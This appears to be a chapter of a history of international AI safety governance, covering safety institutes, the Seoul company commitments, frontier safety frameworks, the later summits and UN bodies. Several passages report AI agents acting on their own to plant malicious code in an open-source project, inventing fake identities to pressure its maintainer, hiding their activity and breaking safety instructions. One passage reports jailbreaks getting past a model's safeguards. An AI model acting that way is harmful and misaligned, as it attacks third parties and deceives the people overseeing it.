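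In other respects the test was easier than a real attack. The network had no defenders or common defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that its performance against good defences was not yet known.

It also estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. But Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could not measure how far its abilities extended beyond them.

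### When a test got out

In late July 2026, a routine cyber evaluation at the institute affected people outside it. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. They created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, though nobody had told them to. Eastern Eye reported that researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

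AISI disclosed the incident itself, changed its security and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. It had also built a simulation to look for the same behaviour in other models, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is how a public testing body should respond to an accident. But an institute that removes restrictions from the most capable models and gives them hacking tasks can cause the harm it exists to prevent, and here AISI was investigating itself.

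### The American partnership and the wider network

On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In the Claude tests, American testers used publicly available jailbreaks to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

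The partnership survived both renamings. In September 2025 the two governments promised to advance it, and in July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. The cooperation may have lasted partly because such assessments suit an administration that wants to know how far behind its competitors are.

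The wider network began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, was not among them. In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they did not need a company's permission. A later exercise, which the British institute described in July 2025, covered agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyber-attacks.

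These exercises were mainly about how to test models, and the British results show why that work is needed. The institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its trend estimates but 100 million in its simulated attacks, and models do better with more tokens. Two governments could therefore disagree about the same model's danger only because one let it run for longer. Until they agree on such details, neither can rely on the other's results.

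By February 2026 the members had dropped "safety" from the network's name as well, changing it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its meetings that year dealt with best practice in evaluation. The narrower purpose probably makes it easier to keep the United States in the network, because a government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still want reliable measurements. The drawback is that the members have not agreed what result, if any, should stop a company from releasing a model.

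Britain has meanwhile made more agreements of its own. In May 2026 it signed one on sharing information and research with Australia's institute, described in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, saying that many countries had become "extremely interested" after the Mythos test.

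### Lasting institutions, borrowed access

The institutes are arguably the most durable result of the summits. Unlike a declaration, an institute has staff who can keep building tests and compare this year's models with last year's. The British institute has kept going under three prime ministers. The American one outlasted the president who created it, but it is weaker evidence of durability because it has little money and no permanent director.

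The institutes have no right of access to the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by testers they select. This slightly overstates the case, because the British institute designed the Mythos tests and published results that Anthropic had not chosen. But Anthropic chose to give the institute access to the model, and in September 2026 it decided differently about a later one.

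Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. An American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. De Zoete, of the British institute, pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, so it had not lost access altogether.

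On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

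The usual remedy is legislation. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that Narayan's accompanying plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A legal duty would help against a company that released a model in Britain before sharing it with the testers, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a company under compulsion might give the testers only what the law specified, whereas cooperative ones have supplied versions without the usual restrictions. I think the duty would be worth that drawback, but it would not have given the testers access to Mythos 5.1, because Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering that one to anybody there.

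## The Seoul summit and the companies' commitments, 2024

The safety institutes cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but sixteen companies promised to set their own limits at the second AI summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Each company would decide in advance what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level.

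### What the governments agreed

The leaders met by video on the first day and the ministers in person on the second, China Daily reported. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", a broader theme than Bletchley's. They also supported cooperation between safety institutes, which formed their network that November. The leaders did no more than "note" the companies' promises, so they took on no duty to enforce them. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign this one, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

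At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a second text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which is more specific about the dangers than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It could also do so if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

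The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. The companies promised to set their own thresholds.

### The eight commitments

The third text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered commitments. Under the first, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They have to consider what the model can do, how well their safeguards work and, where appropriate, outside tests.

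The second commitment is to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, monitor how close each model comes to them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The third commitment is to describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft.

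The fourth of the Seoul Commitments covers what happens when a model reaches a risk threshold. The company may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk that low. This promise is stronger than any in the earlier texts covered in this history. But the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

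The other four commitments are meant to make the system work. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (the fifth commitment) and to assign people and money to the task (the sixth). They also promise to publish how they are implementing their commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information (the seventh). The eighth asks them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company could satisfy it by truthfully reporting that outsiders play no part.

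The introduction required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. It also allowed a company's approach to all eight commitments to "evolve" as long as the company publicly explained why. Both provisions became important later.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the Commitments drew on all three.

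*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule in terms of two measurements, one of how dangerous a model is and one of how well the safeguards work. If the measured danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the company cannot meet that level, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

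Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Anthropic starts with quick tests of a model's biological knowledge. A model that fails them probably could not help much with a biological weapon. But Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of these tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. The results did not prove that the risk was high either, because someone who gets correct answers from a chatbot may still be unable to do the laboratory work. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies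 finish.

Anthropic decided to act without waiting for certainty, and in May 2025 it activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for the relevant models. Separate programs called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and has tightened security to make the models' weights harder to steal.

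The rule therefore led to real safeguards, which Anthropic says it developed to comply. However, the rule depended on how the company chose to interpret uncertain evidence. A competitor in more of a hurry could have concluded from the same results that its model had not crossed the threshold, and released it without the extra protection.

### Who signed and who published

The first sixteen signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, had not signed.

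Before the summit, few companies had a framework to show. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four in September 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, had 11 of the 20 signatories in early 2025, including ten of the original sixteen. By December only Nvidia had been added:

| Framework by December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
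|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Only a narrower document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Not published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The deadline probably led companies to write frameworks sooner, since the number with one nearly tripled in about five months. It had less effect on the Chinese signatories, none of which published a framework. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a domestic Chinese initiative made similar promises, in much the same language, to test for severe threats and be open about what models can do.

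The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, applied a stricter standard than METR's list. In a press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy published as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group said that ten of the original sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents (xAI's was a draft). Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−.

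### What the frameworks leave out

The most detailed comparison comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

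They also calculated what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied whichever company had the best provision. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

| Group | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |

The overall score for this imaginary company is the average of the last column, (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4, or about 54%. That is three times the median, and a company could reach it without inventing a new kind of commitment. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow most from older industries.

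No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Frameworks usually relied on words such as "severe" with no method for measuring severity, although the Seoul Commitments said that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

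Many of the promises were also optional in practice, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for such language, which is one reason Google DeepMind ranked just below Meta. Other rankings place Google DeepMind above Meta.

The scores measure written promises, so a careless company with a long document may outscore a careful one with a short document. The standard is deliberately higher than anything the AI industry has yet achieved. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but the researchers published a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

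It is harder to establish how closely companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposed that outsiders check this, and noted that Anthropic and G42 had already promised such reviews. Anthropic's reviews cover only whether it followed its own procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

xAI provides the clearest warning. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber-attacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

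### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had the highest score and had written the first framework, so its next change mattered more than most. It had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The company kept its existing protections but made the stricter measures that future models might need recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

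Anthropic's main reason was competitive. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic had also found its thresholds much vaguer in use than on paper. It had hoped that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but if the evidence left Anthropic itself unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it was unlikely to convince anyone else. The American government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible".

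Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another of the company's arguments. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it, and a rule like that can make a company less honest about its own models.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. It would still delay a model if it had a clear lead in developing AI that could greatly speed up research, or if all its competitors at that level could show that they had contained the catastrophic risks. In the first case it could delay without losing much ground, and in the second its competitors would be taking care too. It did not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, when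 the danger is greatest and when Anthropic thinks a pause would do the least good.

This is hard to reconcile with the fourth Seoul commitment, which makes no exception for competition. But the introduction to the Commitments lets a company change its approach to any of the eight if it publicly explains why. A company could therefore withdraw even the fourth, the strongest promise made at Seoul, by announcing it. Anthropic explained its change at length, so by those terms it probably did not break its word.

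Anthropic's own pledge had also been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, found an exception in its earlier versions. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund criticised the company for failing to correct people who took the pledge as binding.

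They still saw a loss. Pausing would have required a sacrifice from a leading company, so it would have been a believable signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model will not have the same effect. They also argued that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 (and had recommended *Concrete Problems* for Open Philanthropy ten years earlier), thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, but decided that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep.

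That seems right about honesty, but it does not make the new policy safe. The policy allows Anthropic to justify a release partly by arguing that the model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If each new model from any company could add up to 10% to the total risk (an invented figure), ten releases could multiply that risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, even though every company could truthfully describe its own contribution as small. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. This check is useful, but both bodies are part of the company's own governance. Independent outside review is required only if a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

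Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and its reviewers largely share its concerns, so they were unlikely to be lenient, but the changes are visible in the companies' own documents. Anthropic cannot have caused all of them, because Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in 2025.

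In November 2026, nine months after the pledge ended, Anthropic put off training its next model, though no rule required it to.

### What became law

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul Commitments in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. Several governments have since made the promise to publish a framework a legal requirement.

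The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can sign the code of practice to show that it complies, and must then give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets the code's criteria. This removes one weakness of the Seoul arrangement, since the company no longer decides alone what a framework must contain.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues noted that it was still unclear what would count as a violation. Such a fine is tiny for the largest developers, given that Anthropic announced a valuation of $965 billion in 2026, about a million times as much. The law may also lead companies to promise less,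 because vague frameworks are harder to violate.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on the same kind of framework, and Illinois has its own law, SB 315. These laws do not necessarily apply to the documents that companies wrote for Seoul. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. Keeping the two documents separate probably made it easier to drop the pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary policy.

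The White House chose another voluntary agreement, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Those are sensible things to ask for, since nine of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI examined had scored 10% or less on oversight by a board risk committee.

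## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the move away from safety

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi a year later. Neither title included "safety", and the joint texts also gave the subject less attention than before. The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the word.

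### Paris, February 2025

Britain had restricted the Bletchley agenda to misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it, and about 150 people attended. France and its co-chair, India, brought people from over 100 countries to Paris for a summit with a much longer agenda. The French organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance.

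In their joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the participants listed six priorities, including access to AI, jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. They announced a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. On safety, they wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity" (roughly, misinformation). The statement does not mention risk thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by then.

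The published list of signatories has 58 countries, including China, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* later counted 61 countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025).

Britain and the United States seem to have had nearly opposite objections to the statement. A British government spokesperson said that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, did not explain his country's refusal in his speech to the summit, but he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry just as it was taking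 off, and criticised European rules in particular.

Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns were legitimate, but he advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation, because the rules may protect it from smaller competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not apply to everyone who wanted more from Paris. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, said that the science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, to whom Vance's warning does apply, also called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted more urgency about economic disruption and keeping democracies ahead in AI, as well as about safety.

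President Macron, by contrast, wanted to show that Europe could compete. He announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and promised simpler rules. He also said that people would not trust AI without some regulation, which put him between Vance and the safety researchers. From the French point of view, a summit devoted to catastrophic risks would have left out most of the questions governments faced about AI, such as who would own it and how it would affect jobs.

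A note by the Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), shows that EU officials were already arranging to endorse the statement on 4 February, a week before Vance spoke. His speech therefore does not explain the statement's thin paragraph on safety. American diplomats may have influenced earlier drafts, but France and India had set the agenda.

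### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. Heads of state, technology executives and policymakers met for five days (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian organisers arranged the programme around people, planet and progress, with seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

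The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Other counts go up to 91 countries and organisations.

Governments that disagree on many issues could endorse the declaration because it requires very little of them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in under 900 words. In it, the participants mostly "take note of" products prepared for the summit, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook for training workers.

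The passage that comes closest to addressing safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation". They also welcome the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. They do not say what the security measures should protect people from.

This suited the American position better than the Paris text had, which may explain why the United States signed. Britain's signature is harder to explain, since it had declined to sign in Paris partly over the statement's neglect of national security and then endorsed a declaration that hardly discusses the subject.

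Companies mainly promised money. India's IT minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), while Nolan's headline put the figure at $200 billion. Developers also made voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both would be useful, the second because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But the companies made no promise in New Delhi comparable to their commitment in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain.

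### Four texts compared

The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) grouped Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that emphasised frontier risks, and credited India with a "widened" lens. The wording of the texts suggests France had already widened it.

The table compares the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, and the Paris and New Delhi texts. The Bletchley text is the UK government's, and the Seoul text is the one reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The word counts leave out headings and lists of countries. The share on frontier dangers includes every sentence about the risks of the most capable models or how to respond to them. Another reader might classify some sentences differently and get figures a few points higher or lower.

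| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on the original list | 28 | 27 | 58 | 87 |
| Approximate length in words | 1,140 | 1,710 | 780 | 880 |
| Share on frontier dangers | 45% | 37% | None | None |
| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Strongest term for harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | "risks of AI to information integrity" | None |

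If the sentence praising Bletchley and Seoul counts as one about frontier dangers, the Paris share rises to 4%. Either way, the texts did move away from safety, mostly in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. There was an earlier sign at Seoul, where the leaders, unlike their ministers, gave frontier AI only one sentence and did not call any risk severe.

Safety had largely disappeared from the joint texts that governments signed, but work on it continued around the summits. The Paris deadline led several companies to publish safety frameworks, and an international scientific report on AI safety came out before the Paris and New Delhi meetings.

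The larger number of signatories probably explains some of the change, but not all of it. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. In September 2026, seven countries that had endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts (Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Norway, Singapore and Spain) signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models. These governments were evidently willing to say more about the danger than the hosts wrote into either text.

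### For and against the wider agenda

The case for the wider agenda starts with how few countries make advanced AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In an interview in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar said developing countries worry they may never catch up because AI is moving so fast. Egriselda López of El Salvador added that some countries still lack reliable connectivity. The immediate problem for the government of such a country is that its schools and hospitals may not benefit from AI at all. It has little reason to spend a summit discussing safeguards on a model it cannot afford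 to use and has no power to regulate.

Some supporters of the change went further. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, described the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Ng had been making a similar argument since 2015. The attack on Hugging Face five months after the summit made that argument harder to defend.

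Someone can think access is important and still object to the summits' move away from safety. Other forums already covered AI's other harms, as the organisers of Bletchley had pointed out, but frontier risk had no forum of its own. Many other meetings dealt with jobs, energy and development, and when Paris and New Delhi took up those subjects too, leaders no longer had a regular meeting devoted to the most severe risks.

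The dilution argument seems the stronger one for these two summits, though the wider agenda had a good claim to a summit somewhere. Access and safety are also easier to combine than the texts suggest. A country with no testing laboratory has to take a developer's word that a model is safe, so helping it build a laboratory serves both aims. The New Delhi declaration comes close to this with its shared tools and benchmarks, but it doesn't name a danger to test for.

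### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Participants in Paris had also reaffirmed plans for two United Nations bodies. UN members had agreed on these in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly set them up in 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 members from all five UN regions. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all 193 member states.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late. In the panel's press release, quoted by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio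 said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The word "catastrophic" had been missing from the summit texts since Bletchley. The panel can use it partly because scientists do not need every government to agree to each sentence. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 states. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

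The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is fairly direct evidence that the move away from safety reflected the priorities of governments, which write the declarations. Companies, academics and campaigners had mostly not lost interest in the subject.

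The results in Geneva reflected that priority. EJIL: Talk! found that access to the technology was the only theme that ran through the national statements and might lead to real commitments. The participants were divided even on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not.

Tammsaar and López, who chaired the Dialogue, published a summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include severe risks from frontier models.

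Komaitis (2026) argued in *The Internet Had a North Star* that governments agree that AI needs governance but not on its purpose. The internet's founders at least shared the aim of enabling networks to connect. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) noted that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on anything specific.

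Meanwhile, the two leading powers, the United States and China, were building groups of their own. At the US Pax Silica summit on technology supply chains in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a Brookings discussion pointed out that no Western country had joined China's organisation, and some worried that the two initiatives would divide AI governance into rival camps.

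### September 2026

National leaders again addressed frontier risk in a joint text on 21 September, as they gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) lists twenty countries and the EU as joining, while Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists 21 and the European Commission.

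Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) sets out the three demands. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The leaders also wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, which partly reconciles safety with the wider agenda.

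The Call goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, but it isn't binding, doesn't specify the thresholds, and doesn't ask for a pause. Enikos' *AI*, a Greek report on an interview the two leaders gave to Politico, says that Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN, but was willing to leave the UN's role open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Enikos took this as a reference to President Trump.

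The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the joint statement, according to Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Their absence is its obvious weakness. Three of the four countries that had hosted AI summits stayed out, and the signatories had jurisdiction over very few of the leading developers.

The UN panel published a report on the Hugging Face attack the same day. According to Zaobao, the panel concluded that the agents had set their own goals, knowingly broken safety instructions and hidden what they were doing. It suggested several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power: restricting the tools agents can use, recording and monitoring their activity, and building in ways to cut them off. This was a notable step because the panel had made no policy recommendations in July, although its advice concerned engineering more than law.

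Later that week Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, in addition to the hotline for AI incidents. The Americans called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The two countries together have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the UN panel's comparison, so even a modest agreement between them could affect more frontier models than the twenty-country Call. But they had agreed only to talk and to report emergencies, and no other government is included.

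### Geneva and the Emirates

Two meetings in 2027 will show whether leaders take up the Call's demands. The second UN Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May, and its new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. This session may be the last, because the General Assembly has so far mandated none after it. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June.

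The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit after that. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris and New Delhi texts, and it also signed the September Call, which asks for mandatory testing of frontier models. Making testing mandatory would still need the agreement of the governments whose companies build the models.

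## The International AI Safety Report, 2024–2026

Governments at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a scientific survey of the risks, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. His team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a first full edition before Paris and a second before New Delhi. Leaders had a recent account of the most severe risks at each of these meetings, but the joint texts from Paris and New Delhi hardly mentioned those risks.

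### How the experts write it

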